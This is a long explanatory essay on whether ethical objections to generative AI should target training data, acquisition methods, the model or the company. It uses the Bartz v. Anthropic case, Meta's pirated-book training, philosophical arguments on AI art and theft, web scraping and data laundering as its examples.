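# Whether ethical objections to generative AI should target the model, its training data or the company behind it

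## How a generative model is made, sold and used

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in answer to a request. It relies on a model, a very large set of numbers that a company or research group has tuned on existing books, web pages, pictures and other works. Those works are the model's training data. Most of the people who made them never agreed to this use, and many of them object to generative AI on ethical grounds, as do many readers and programmers. Some object to the use of the works, some to how companies got them, some to the model itself, and others to the companies.

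A writer might download a free model onto her laptop, turn off the internet connection, paste in an essay and ask for typos. If she corrected the missing full stop and doubled "the" that it found, then published the essay, a reader might still tell her that she should not have used the model. The novelist Cory Doctorow described much the same routine on the blog Pluralistic in February 2026, and expected much the same reaction. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025), an encyclopedia chapter, discloses in a footnote that generative AI helped with the spelling. The writer in the example paid nothing for the model and used it without sending her essay to anyone, so if she did wrong, the wrong probably comes from the model's history before she downloaded it.

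### From the novel to the dataset

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes how a generative model is made and used as a supply chain with eight stages. People create works, someone turns the works into digital files, and someone gathers the files into a dataset. A developer trains a model on the dataset, often trains it further for a particular purpose, and then releases it. Users generate outputs with it, and the developer adjusts the model based on those outputs. Different people can act at each stage, and the chain can loop because outputs are sometimes used as training data.

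The case of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* shows who these people are. In 2024, Bartz and two other writers sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in unusual detail where the copies came from and where they went.

Publication is the only stage that Bartz chose, although Lee and colleagues describe creators as part of the supply chain "whether they would like to be or not". She put the novel on sale for people to buy and read, which is not the same as agreeing to training. Even her publisher probably could not have agreed for her. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit that thirteen other authors brought against the owner of Facebook, the same court noted that individual authors, and generally not publishers, hold the right to license books for training.

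The next step is to acquire the works. Unknown people had already put *The Lost Night* into three pirate collections, and Anthropic downloaded all three. Co-founder Ben Mann took Books3, with 196,640 books, in early 2021, and at least five million more books from Library Genesis that June. The company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. This gave it a free library and avoided what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying one. In 2024 it began buying print books instead, often second-hand, and bought millions. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. *The Lost Night* was among the books they scanned, so Anthropic held the novel both as a pirated file and as a scan of a copy it had bought. Bartz had authorised neither, but someone who objects only to the piracy should have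 no objection to the scan.

Books are the best-documented source of training data, but they make up a small part of most datasets. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2, early language models from Facebook's owner, Meta, came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that scrapes the web (copies pages in bulk with automated software) and gives the results away. The people who collect works often don't know the people who train models on them.

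Anthropic's engineers then chose sets of books from the library for what they called "data mixes" and compared the effects of using more, fewer or different books. They valued books like Bartz's for the quality of the prose, because paying customers wanted the model to produce writing of that quality. Software made a working copy of each chosen book, removed page numbers and other repeating text, and converted the rest into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. At least one book by each of the three authors went through every stage, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. As an illustration, assume that Bartz's was *The Lost Night*.

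An author normally learns none of this at the time. Bartz has the details because she went to court. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of "trillions of tokens", some of which "may be protected by copyright", but names no works. Yet in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59% of novelists said they knew that their books had been used to train language models without permission or payment. The survey covered 258 authors and 74 industry insiders, according to The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors' work*. The 59% figure measures what novelists believe. A novelist who finds her own title in Books3 has good grounds for that belief, but no one could check it using disclosures like OpenAI's.

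### What training does to the novel

Training a text model consists mostly of having a computer predict the next word, billions or trillions of times. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". In a simplified version with invented numbers, the only possible words are "right", "around", "back" and "purple". The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make it up, start out random, so each word gets about a 25% chance. In the training data, the sentence ends with "right". The training program calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the chance given to the correct word, which here is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. "Right" now gets perhaps 26%. Other sentences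 in the training data end with "around" or "back", and almost none with "purple", so after many corrections the chances settle near 70% for "right", 16% for "around", 13% for "back" and 1% for "purple". The penalty for "right" has dropped to about 0.36. To write text, the program picks a word at random according to these chances, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process for the next word.

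This is also, roughly, why a language model can find typos. After one "the", a second "the" is a very improbable next word.

During training, the model predicts the words in a passage from Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* one after another. Each prediction slightly adjusts the model's weights, as do predictions on every other book and web page in the dataset. The result is a file of numbers with no titles, chapters or labelled place for the novel. An engineer could find and delete the book in the dataset, but doing so after training would not change the weights.

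A model's size is another clue to how much of its training text it might contain. BLOOM, a freely downloadable model from 2022, has 176 billion weights, and its makers trained it on 1.6 terabytes of text. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up a little over a fifth of the space that the text did. It is too small to hold an uncompressed copy of all the text, but it has plenty of room for copies of some passages.

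Weights may contain works even though they are not a folder of files, just as a compressed photograph still shows the picture without being stored as a list of coloured dots. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of what they trained on, while Bartz and her fellow plaintiffs contended that every finished model retains "compressed" copies. Both sides have an obvious interest in the answer. The court assumed the plaintiffs were right on this point without deciding it. The disagreement is about memorisation, which occurs when a model retains training works closely enough that someone can extract passages from the model.

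### Subscription or download

A finished model can reach the public in two main ways, and the difference matters a good deal to the woman with the laptop.

Anthropic runs its model, Claude, as a closed service. The weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls, and people use the model through an account. Some use is free, but heavy users and companies pay, which brought in over a billion dollars a year by the time of the court's order. Anthropic receives whatever users type, and it can filter requests and answers, change the model at any time or close an account. Because of these filters, Bartz and the other plaintiffs did not allege that any user had ever received an infringing copy of their books from Claude.

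Meta's Llama models are open-weight, which means that people can download their weights free, subject to some restrictions. Meta trained Llama 1 and 2 partly on Books3, the pirate collection that included *The Lost Night*, so the novel very likely helped to shape a free download as well as a paid service. Meta later added books from Library Genesis and from Anna's Archive, a compilation of pirate libraries. It did not request a licence from any of the thirteen authors who sued it. Meta also had commercial reasons for giving the models away. In the lawsuit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited the company's forecast of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. However, the forecast covers all of Meta's generative AI, and one more download may be worth nothing to the company.

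Once the model file is on a laptop, the provider has little further involvement. Lee and colleagues point out that a company cannot in practice enforce its rules of use after it has released the weights. The model also does not need to send data to the provider. Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *Discernment* (2026), described network logs in which the local chatbot neither sent nor received data.

The last stage is the prompt. A user types "find typos" and gets a cleaner essay. Bartz receives nothing for this use and never learns of it. The output contains no sentence from her novel *The Lost Night*, although the model was trained on it and millions of other works.

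### Doing a wrong and sharing in one

The woman who used her laptop to find typos did not pirate a library or train a model, so if she is to blame, it is most likely through complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. Any charge of complicity needs an underlying wrong and something that ties the accused to it. A neighbour who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, is complicit in the burglary. Many people would say the same of someone who knowingly buys the stolen silver afterwards, although theories of complicity differ on why, since the buyer did nothing to help with the break-in. The woman resembles the buyer more than the neighbour, because the copying was over before she used the model.

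Some users do act as principals. Suppose a user asks for a chapter of *The Lost Night* and gets one. Lee and colleagues offer three ways to see this: the user is the copier and the software a neutral tool; the service is the copier and the user resembles the unwitting buyer of a pirated book; or the two are partners, like a patron who commissions a copy of a painting and the artist who paints it. A request to check for typos fits none of these, because the output copies nobody's work. However, if the weights contain the novel, the laptop's owner made another copy of it herself when she downloaded them.

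The length of the chain also makes blame hard to place. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) discuss the problem of "many hands", in which responsibility is lost because so many people share it, and observe that users can often see little of what happened earlier in the chain. Ignorance may well excuse a user who could not have found out, though it is a weaker excuse for someone who has read the court's account of Books3.

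Objectors themselves often run several wrongs together. On hidde.blog in 2025, a writer from the web industry gave reasons for avoiding generative AI by default: companies take works without permission, treat art as mere input, underpay the workers who help to refine the models, use a great deal of electricity and supply armies. All of these may be sound complaints, but a licence for every book would do nothing for the workers, and better wages would do nothing for Bartz. There are four candidate targets:

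- The training data: it is wrong to train a model on people's works without their agreement, however the developer came by the copies.
- The acquisition: the wrong lies in how the developer got the works, for example by pirate download, and training on properly obtained copies would be acceptable.
- The model: the finished model is itself the wrongful thing, most plausibly because its weights contain the works.
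- The company: the wrong lies in how the provider behaves and profits, and the software is no more tainted than any other tool.

Three ways of finding the same typos help to tell these targets apart.

| Case | Training data | Where it runs | What the provider gets from each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid closed service | Works used without permission, pirated books included | The provider's computers | Custom, and the user's text |
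| Open-weight model trained on pirated books, run offline | The same | The user's laptop | Nothing directly |
| Licensed-data model, run offline | Only works that are out of copyright, openly licensed or licensed from their owners | The user's laptop | Nothing directly |

When a user moves from the paid service to the offline model trained on pirated books, their dealings with the provider change but the training data doesn't. If they then switch to the model trained on licensed data, the training data changes and those dealings stay the same. Licensed-data models exist, with some loss of quality. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Sewon Min and colleagues trained a language model on public-domain and permissively licensed text and found that it did worse on subjects where such text is scarce.

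The two offline cases look identical from the outside. People who run models at home often name the program they use, such as Ollama, but Ollama can run many different models. Knowing that a model is "open" doesn't help much either, because many developers who publish their weights publish nothing about their training data. To find out which case she is in, the woman with the laptop would have to look up which model she downloaded and hope that its makers had disclosed what they trained it on.

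## The view that the wrong lies in using people's works as training data

Anthropic pirated one copy of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* and bought another. If the wrong lies in the training itself, this difference hardly matters, because Anthropic would have wronged Bartz by training a model on her novel without her agreement even if it had paid full price.

Many authors seem to hold roughly this view. Some novels now carry a notice on the copyright page forbidding anyone to train generative AI on the book. *Don't train your model on my novel*, a paper about these notices, reports them in a sizeable minority of recent books, both traditionally published and self-published. The notices probably have no legal force, but a company that trains on the book ignores the notice whether it bought or pirated the copy.

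### Four reasons to object

Authors and artists give at least four reasons for the objection, often several at once. Suppose that after training its model, Anthropic sent each author a cheque she hadn't asked for, paying a fair price for every book. Whether this would resolve her objection depends on the reason for it.

The simplest reason is property. Bartz made the novel, so she owns it, and other people need her permission to use it. The designer Louie Mantia argues in *Training AI* (2024) that people own what they make from the moment they make it, and that the "public" web is free to access but not free to use. *The Author Is Sovereign* (2025), a short manifesto, would hold governments and universities to the same rule as AI developers. Paying owners doesn't resolve the objection if they never agreed to sell. However, owners can sell their rights, and if Bartz had sold all of hers to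 a film studio, the complaint would belong to the studio.

Other people care more about labour. Bartz worked to write the prose that made her novel useful to Anthropic. Copyhype, a site about copyright, points out that nobody questions paying AI engineers, chip makers and power companies, so it is odd to treat authors as the one supplier with no right to negotiate. Paying authors would do much to address this objection, if anyone could work out the amount. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that a startup called Musical AI raised $4.5 million in January 2026 to calculate how much each input contributes to a model's output. The contribution of one novel among trillions of tokens might be disappointingly small.

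Someone who objects to the lack of consent thinks that Anthropic should have asked authors for permission, however much it was willing to pay. Authors would not all give the same answer. *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes the philosopher Craig Warmke as saying that he and his coauthors write partly to influence language models, and that he found it hard to understand an academic who would rather have a $100 cheque. Warmke probably has little to complain about if a company trains on his papers, but an author who would have refused any sum has a strong complaint that the cheque does not address.

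The exploitation objection is about who profits. *Dream machine* describes the argument that unlicensed training transfers wealth from a scattered group of working creatives to a few technology platforms and their shareholders, and that the platforms' products may then replace those creatives. Consent doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation, since people agree to terrible wages when they have no better offer. A single fair payment also does little for an illustrator who then loses her commissions.

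### Goetze's case for labour theft

The best-known philosophical defence of the objection, Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024), uses all four reasons. Goetze sided with artists protesting against image generators such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. The artists called the generators thieves' tools, and Goetze examined in what sense that could be true.

Training a generator on people's pictures is not theft in the sense that burglary is, because scraping leaves every picture where it was, although an open letter against AI illustration called the generators "the greatest art heist in history". Plagiarism fits some cases. Generators occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, and a student who hands in a generated picture as her own work deceives her teacher, which is a different wrong from theft. Users of Stable Diffusion also found they could get attractive fantasy scenes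 by typing the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, and Rutkowski says that interest in his commissioned work fell. But artists have always imitated each other, and Goetze concedes that style theft shows bad behaviour by some users without making every use of a generator theft.

That leaves theft of labour. One digital artist compared developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. Goetze builds this into an argument with the help of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who based property on work:

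1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. When someone works on materials that she is entitled to use, she mixes her labour with them and comes to own the result.
3. Creative work has materials of this kind: language, ideas, stories, techniques and works that have entered the public domain. An artist who makes a picture from them owns the picture.
4. A developer who builds a model from the picture is using what belongs to the artist. The developer also works hard, but so does a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain, and the baking gives him no right to the grain.
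5. The developer therefore had no right to use the picture.

This differs from Karl Marx's complaint that workers under capitalism sell their labour for less than it is worth, because the artists never sold the developers anything.

The same argument seems to imply that an art student who learned to paint dragons by studying Rutkowski's is also a thief, since she too made use of something that belonged to him. It would follow either that most art is theft or that training image generators isn't, and Goetze accepts neither conclusion.

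The solution starts with a broader definition of theft, as using something that belongs to another person without her consent, whether or not she loses it. The student didn't ask Rutkowski for permission, but consent can be implicit. Artists who share their work know that other artists will learn from it, and generally approve. There was no such understanding about the mass collection of pictures for training, and until recently most artists didn't know it was happening. Goetze compares this to social media, where people share details of their lives to keep up with friends and the company uses those details to target advertisements. Because developers went beyond the use that artists had accepted, they needed to ask for permission.

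Locke's theory supports this argument less than it appears to. It explains why the artist has a say at all, but what she can refuse depends on the customs of sharing, which change. An artist who posts a picture in late 2026 knows that someone may train a model on it. That probably doesn't amount to agreement, any more than cyclists agree to theft by parking at the station. The notices in novels are decent evidence that many authors have not accepted the practice, but most recent novels carry no notice, and it is hard to know what its absence means.

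Goetze adds an argument from fairness. Locke allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Image generators don't use up pictures, so this rule doesn't directly apply, and Goetze turns to the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that inequalities in goods such as income and opportunity are just only if they benefit the worst off. Image generators threaten the livelihoods of animators and illustrators, many of them already badly paid, while the gains go to companies like Google and Microsoft. A generator draws on up to billions of pictures and can serve a whole market quickly, while a human artist who learns from Rutkowski produces pictures slowly. This is why Goetze thinks that even royalties wouldn't remove the injustice. Rawls also counted the social basis of self-respect among the goods to be shared fairly, and Goetze argues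 that developers damage it when they disregard the wishes of artists as a group.

Goetze applies the conclusion beyond image generators. If training on pictures from the web without permission is wrong, so is training on text, video and audio, and ChatGPT is theft as much as Midjourney is. Some models that generate nothing, such as those that only interpret language, may be theft as well. Goetze exempts programs with hand-written rules, and would exempt an older type of image generator if its developer used only public-domain or permitted works.

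However, the argument about consent extends to text models more easily than the argument about fairness does, because the unfairness depends on whose work a model replaces. A program that finds typos competes with proofreaders and hardly at all with Andrea Bartz. In the case of the woman who checks her essay on a laptop, Goetze's objection rests almost entirely on the missing consent.

### The objection that people learn without asking too

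The obvious reply is that everyone learns from other people's work. The Prindle Institute (2024), which publishes essays on ethics, summarises the argument AI's defenders make. A person may read, watch and listen to as much as she likes and use what she learns in new work. An AI program does the same with what it finds online, so if she does nothing wrong, the program doesn't either. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) makes a political version of the argument on behalf of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, saying that anyone with legal access to information should be free to read, analyse and build on it. The firm invests in AI companies, which would save a great deal of money if this were accepted.

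The Prindle Institute essay answers that only human beings, or at least intelligent beings with moral status, can "learn" or "study", and that the argument wrongly counts software among them. This is a fair point about software, but the people who train it are human beings. Suppose a linguist runs a program over ten thousand novels to count how often "right" follows "she turned". She hasn't asked any of the novelists, and few people would say she has wronged them. Training a language model is, very roughly, that count on an enormous scale. Someone who objects to the training but not to the linguist's count has to explain the difference, and can't do so by saying that software can't learn, because the linguist's software can't learn either.

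Shoemaker's 2024 paper *Is AI Art Theft?* develops the objection most fully. It is about what copyright law ought to protect, rather than what it protects now. Shoemaker imagines a digital artist, David Davidson, who lives on commissions and discovers that Midjourney can produce a Valkyrie riding a griffon in his style within seconds. Davidson complains that he is losing customers, that Midjourney is free-riding on his work, and that he can't control what people make in his style, which might include posters for political causes he detests.

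Shoemaker takes artists' loss of customers seriously but does not consider it theft. Power looms also ruined weavers without taking anything that belonged to them, and Shoemaker argues that artists have no better claim than weavers to protection from a new machine.

The free-riding complaint is closer to the charge of theft. Shoemaker answers that accepting it would turn copyright into something like a patent. An American patent lets an inventor stop other people from using the invention, so patents are hard to get. The invention has to be new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8% of applications filed between 1996 and 2005 led to a patent. Copyright comes free with any original work, even a doodle, and protects mainly against copying. If copyright were as strong as a patent, artists would have to license whatever had influenced them, and struggling artists would probably pay the big owners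 of popular culture far more than they earned from their own licences.

Shoemaker considers a right against AI training only and calls it ad hoc, because human artists also free-ride on earlier art and the only reason to single out AI would be to protect artists' jobs. On public policy, Shoemaker expects consumers to gain more from cheap pictures than artists lose.

Davidson's complaint about control fits better with a French and German tradition in which an author has a personal bond with the work. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that someone who publishes a book without permission makes the author speak against his will. Shoemaker replies that training doesn't show the pictures to an audience, so it doesn't make anyone speak. A user could pass off a generated picture as a Davidson, but that would be the user's deception.

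Much of this depends on the claim that a finished generator contains no copies. Shoemaker compares the generator to a journal in which a visitor to the Louvre has recorded the sculptures' heights, materials and curves for a friend who wants to become a sculptor. The comparison is weaker for any work a model has memorised.

The charge that a special rule for AI would be ad hoc is also open to question, because scale can matter morally even when each separate act is harmless. Anyone may look out of a window and notice a car's number plate, but most people would want a say if a company photographed every number plate in the city, every day, and sold the records. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training, a "learnright", and defends it partly by pointing to how much information AI systems can process. The blogger giovanh (2025), in *why training ai cant be ip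 theft*, opposes any such right because it would let publishers show people a work while forbidding them to use it in creating anything new. That would be a bad rule for human readers. A right limited to training models in bulk would do much less damage, although it would need careful drafting to spare the linguist.

Goetze and Shoemaker disagree less than their titles suggest. Shoemaker thinks it very plausible that artists have a complaint of distributive justice, and compares AI pictures to an invasive plant. Native plants also grow in soil that earlier plants made, but they leave room for others. Shoemaker's remedy is much more public money for the arts. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, likewise argues that copyright is the wrong tool for generative AI. Goetze leaves legal details aside. The two disagree about whether developers also took something that belonged to the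 artists. To answer Shoemaker's comparison with human artists, Goetze has to rely on a claim about customs of sharing. The comparison fails if artists really do accept human imitators but reject training, and are entitled to draw that line.

### Looking for a right that spares human readers

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), the philosopher James McIntyre tried to justify the line. Bozenhard's *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026) summarises and criticises his two arguments.

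One argument accepts, at least provisionally, the patent-like right that Shoemaker feared, which would let creators block almost any use of their work. That would include human learning, but people's right to freedom of thought typically outweighs the creator's right. The argument holds that AI models have no moral status and so no freedom of thought. Nothing therefore outweighs the creator's right in their case, so developers need permission.

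This is a neat answer to the charge of being ad hoc, because the right is the same against everyone and only the excuse differs. But it depends on authorship giving people such a sweeping right, and Bozenhard reports that McIntyre ends up doubting that it does. The linguist is also a difficult case, because she has freedom of thought even though her software doesn't, and she is using the software to think about novels. Anthropic's engineers could try the same defence, though it sounds less convincing from people building a commercial product.

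McIntyre preferred an argument about art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at its pictures but forbid them to take photographs. The owner of a website may similarly admit human readers but forbid programs that collect data for AI training. The argument does not depend on a patent-like right or a theory of how human learning differs from training, because remembering a painting is within the gallery's rules and photographing it is not.

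Bozenhard objects that the right belongs to the gallery's owner, who makes the rules and is often not the painter. McIntyre replies that creators can negotiate with owners, sometimes from a strong position. Perhaps a few famous artists can, but most depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, and on large websites in much the same way. Bozenhard gives the example of Meta, which trains AI on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007 and in many countries gives users no practical way to opt out. Meta both sets the rules on these sites and uses the work posted there. An illustrator who finds her customers on Instagram can accept the training or give up those customers.

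The gallery argument is also limited as support for the view that training is the wrong, because a ban on cameras is a rule about how someone may capture a work. Nobody in the gallery owner's position had set such a rule when Anthropic's contractors scanned *The Lost Night*. Perhaps the notice on the copyright page could serve as the rule, but then the author would need a right to impose conditions on a book that somebody else now owns, which is most of what McIntyre was trying to prove.

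Bozenhard instead starts from a difference between people and machines. Human creators bear "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other people's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, find a piece of fan fiction dull, or condemn a plagiarist. They can ask a writer to justify what she borrowed. People may even have to explain why they read something, such as a collection of misogynistic jokes. An AI model isn't a person, so it can't deserve praise or blame or justify itself. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on this kind of responsibility, and that without it people would care less about attribution, originality and trust. This gives society a reason to restrict AI training without restricting human learning.

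Artists do seem to answer to each other in a way that models can't. But photocopiers and cameras can't deserve blame either, and nobody concludes that every use of a camera wrongs someone. People answer for what they do with machines. Anthropic's engineers chose which books to train on, and anyone could ask them why. Bozenhard anticipates something like this reply and answers that so many people may then be responsible that there is a confusing abundance of responsibility. That would be a problem, but a different one from having no one to hold responsible.

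Bozenhard also admits that nobody has yet formulated a concrete property right on this basis. The gap seems to be more than a detail, because a practice can be bad for creative culture without wronging Bartz in particular. The objection to training on her novel needs a reason why she herself has a complaint.

### Whether training takes anything that authors own

Bartz can sell her novel, read it and leave it to her heirs exactly as before, which raises the question of what Anthropic took.

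Everyday cases give some support to Goetze's answer that use without consent can be theft. A neighbour who borrows your bicycle every night and returns it before breakfast has wronged you, even if you never notice. But you can't ride the bicycle while your neighbour has it, whereas many people can use the same novel at once. *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the theorist Matteo Pasquinelli, who regards copyright as a way of creating artificial scarcity in things that cost almost nothing to copy.

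Authors and artists can lose income to generative AI, but the loss often has little to do with whether their own works were in the training data. If Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had left out every picture by Rutkowski and trained on ten thousand other fantasy artists, its generator might still have cost him commissions. Conversely, a model trained on an obscure poem probably costs the poet nothing. So someone who objects to the use itself can't rely on lost income to show that a developer wronged everyone whose work it used.

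It is also unclear whether copyright reflects a moral right. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant it in order to promote progress in science and the useful arts. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes American copyright as a trade-off between encouraging authors and giving the public access, and finds that scholars disagree about which side AI training falls on. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern concludes that it doesn't matter whether training is "immoral", and that the only question for copyright law should be whether training advances science and the arts.

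The history of copyright doesn't much help the authors' case either. England's Statute of Anne of 1710, the first recognisably modern copyright law, gave exclusive printing rights for 14 years. *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a historian who concluded that the right really belonged to publishers. *Copyright and AI training* describes the statute more favourably, as an attempt to encourage learning by securing a living for authors or other owners. Copyright also expires, which *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) takes as a sign that knowledge ultimately belongs to the public. Expiry is at least a problem for anyone who follows Locke. If writing a novel gives its author the same kind of ownership as building a house, it is hard to see why only the novel should pass to the public after some decades.

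Other legal traditions do treat an author's rights as moral ones. According to *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), French and German law protect an author's right to decide when to disclose a work, to withdraw it, to be credited by name or pseudonym, and to have others respect the work's integrity. These rights govern how a work reaches the public and in whose name. A right to stop people from using a computer to learn from the work would add considerably to them. Philosophers also defend moral foundations for intellectual property. *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports on a new book by Adam Moore of the University of Washington that does so with AI in mind. *Some Thoughts on AI Art* sensibly points out that lawmakers wrote the current rules for a world without such AI, so the rules can't show that training is morally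 fine.

These doubts weaken the property argument most, but the other arguments can succeed without it. An unpaid intern may have a complaint of exploitation even though she owns nothing her employer used. Consent can matter without ownership too. If you tell a friend a story over dinner and he sells it to a newspaper, he has wronged you, whoever owned the story. Unlike that story, Bartz's novel was published for strangers to read, but she published it with some understanding of what people would do with it. She can reasonably object when a company goes beyond that understanding to make a commercial product. How serious a wrong that is, and whether it counts as theft, remains open. Silk (2025), a philosopher writing for the Prindle Institute, warns that stating the objection carelessly could expand copyright too far or suppress artistic expression. A complaint that a company exceeded the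 terms on which people shared their work is narrower than a complaint of theft, and easier to defend.

### Every model trained on such works

If training on people's works without their agreement is wrong, it is wrong whoever does it. Suppose that a university bought a hundred thousand novels, trained a model on them without asking the authors and gave the model away. It would have committed no piracy and made no profit, but it would still have done what the authors' notices forbid. Giving the model away would not entitle it to use the novels. Free distribution might even make the unfairness worse, since an illustrator can compete with an expensive generator more easily than with a free one.

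The model's purpose also matters little on this view. Goetze notes that developers first used the technology behind image generators to write descriptions of pictures automatically. Such software can describe a photograph to a blind person, but if its developer trained it on pictures scraped without permission, making it was wrong, just as making Midjourney was. Some people will accept that, and others will take it as a sign that the view goes too far. Someone who objects mainly to exploitation can more easily distinguish the two, because describing a photograph to a blind user doesn't take a commission from an illustrator.

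On this view, the basic objection applies to the paid service and the free download trained on pirated books, but not to models trained on licensed data. It applies even though the woman with the laptop pays nobody and works offline, because neither fact changes how the developer trained the model that finds her typos.

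## The view that the wrong lies in how the works were obtained

On the acquisition view, a company may train a model on a novel without asking the novelist, as long as it obtained its copy honestly. Training is treated like learning Italian from a textbook. Someone who shoplifts the textbook has wronged the bookshop, but few people would say that learning the Italian was a second wrong. On this view, Anthropic wronged Andrea Bartz when it pirated *The Lost Night*, but not when it bought a copy and scanned it.

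This view appeals to people who find the objection to training too sweeping. It implies that a linguist who counts words in ten thousand novels does nothing wrong, provided she bought or borrowed them, and its defenders don't have to explain how software differs from a human reader. They must still say which ways of getting works are dishonest, and scraping, one of the most common, is also the hardest to judge.

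### Four ways to get a poem

Suppose a poet posts a poem on her website and later includes it in a printed collection. A developer who wants the poem could scrape the page. Her site sends the page to anyone who requests it, so if the developer wrongs her, it is probably through what it does with the copy afterwards.

She might instead have asked scrapers to keep out. Websites commonly do this with robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, or with a sentence in their terms of use. Neither stops a scraper from copying the pages anyway. A developer who ignores the request is roughly like a visitor who takes photographs in McIntyre's gallery despite the ban on cameras. However, many sites made no request until developers already had their pages. Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within a year, site owners had restricted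 at least 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. By then, developers had been training on copies of C4 for years.

The developer could also download the poet's collection from a pirate library. Somebody else made the copy, but the developer gets for free a book that other readers pay for, and may help to spread it. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users upload pieces of files to each other while they download. Meta has argued that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair purpose, Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

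Finally, the developer could buy the collection and scan it. The poet earns a royalty only if the copy is new.

Most people would probably call piracy the worst of these ways to obtain a work and purchase the best. Piracy undermines the system that pays authors, which explains the ranking better than what the poet receives in each case. She earns nothing from a pirated file, a scraped page or a second-hand book, but the second-hand book exists only because somebody once bought it new.

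### Search engines and archives scrape too

Cory Doctorow, the novelist who checks for typos with an offline model, argued in *How to Think About Scraping* (2023) that scraping is often a good thing even when the site's owner objects. Search engines have to copy pages to index them, and the Internet Archive copies pages so that people can still read them after the owners change or delete them.

Owners can have bad reasons for refusing permission. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a program that collected the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in 2020 and shut down their accounts in 2021. If everyone who collected data from a site needed the owner's permission, Facebook could choose who studied its advertising.

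Copyright law has treated copying for search similarly. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the authors' and publishers' lawsuits against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that American courts have for two decades followed the principle that copying is fair if it doesn't convey an author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for copyright owners, argues in the same litigation that the search-engine cases are different.

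One difference is purpose. An image search engine shows a small version of a photograph and sends people to the photographer's page, while a generator trained on the photograph sends nobody. The other is scale. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its pictures and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers, and that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. The foundation was paying to serve companies that were building commercial products.

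The point about scale fits the acquisition view well, because overloading a charity's servers is wrong whatever the scraper does with the pages, and an archive that did the same would be equally at fault. The point about purpose fits much less well. If copying a photograph is acceptable for a search index but wrong for a training set, the real objection is to the training. Doctorow argues similarly in his essay. He condemns scraping that invades people's privacy or helps companies exploit creative workers, but he blames those aims and considers copyright a clumsy tool against them.

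Ordinary scraping of open pages therefore gives the acquisition view little support. Scraping against a site owner's stated wishes supports it better, though the New York University case suggests that those wishes can't always be decisive. A poet who doesn't want her poem used has a better claim to respect than a company that doesn't want anyone to study its advertisements.

### Data laundering

The company that trains a model is often not the one that scraped the data. In a 2022 post on the blog Waxy, the writer and programmer Andy Baio described one version of this, which he called "AI data laundering". Researchers at a university or nonprofit gather works on the grounds that they are doing research, and publish the collection. A company then trains a commercial model on it. Baio's main example was Meta's video generator Make-A-Video, which was trained partly on WebVid-10M, a set of over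 ten million clips that Oxford researchers had collected from the stock-footage company Shutterstock. In another case, Stability AI helped fund the nonprofit that compiled the training data for Stable Diffusion.

The practice resembles money laundering in that the data changes hands. A university can offer a justification for collecting the data that a company couldn't, and the company ends up with it anyway. But money launderers hide where money came from, while these researchers mostly published detailed papers about their sources. How bad the transfer is depends a good deal on the company's part in it. Paying a nonprofit to scrape pictures for a planned product is hardly different from scraping them oneself. A company that finds a published dataset years later is at least a step further removed from the scraping.

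The German nonprofit LAION published a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures, with captions. It first downloaded the pictures to check that the captions matched. They included a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION downloaded from the website of a stock agency whose terms forbade automated programs. Kneschke sued. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024, because German copyright law lets research organisations copy works to analyse them by computer. The court held that this applied even though companies might later train on the dataset.

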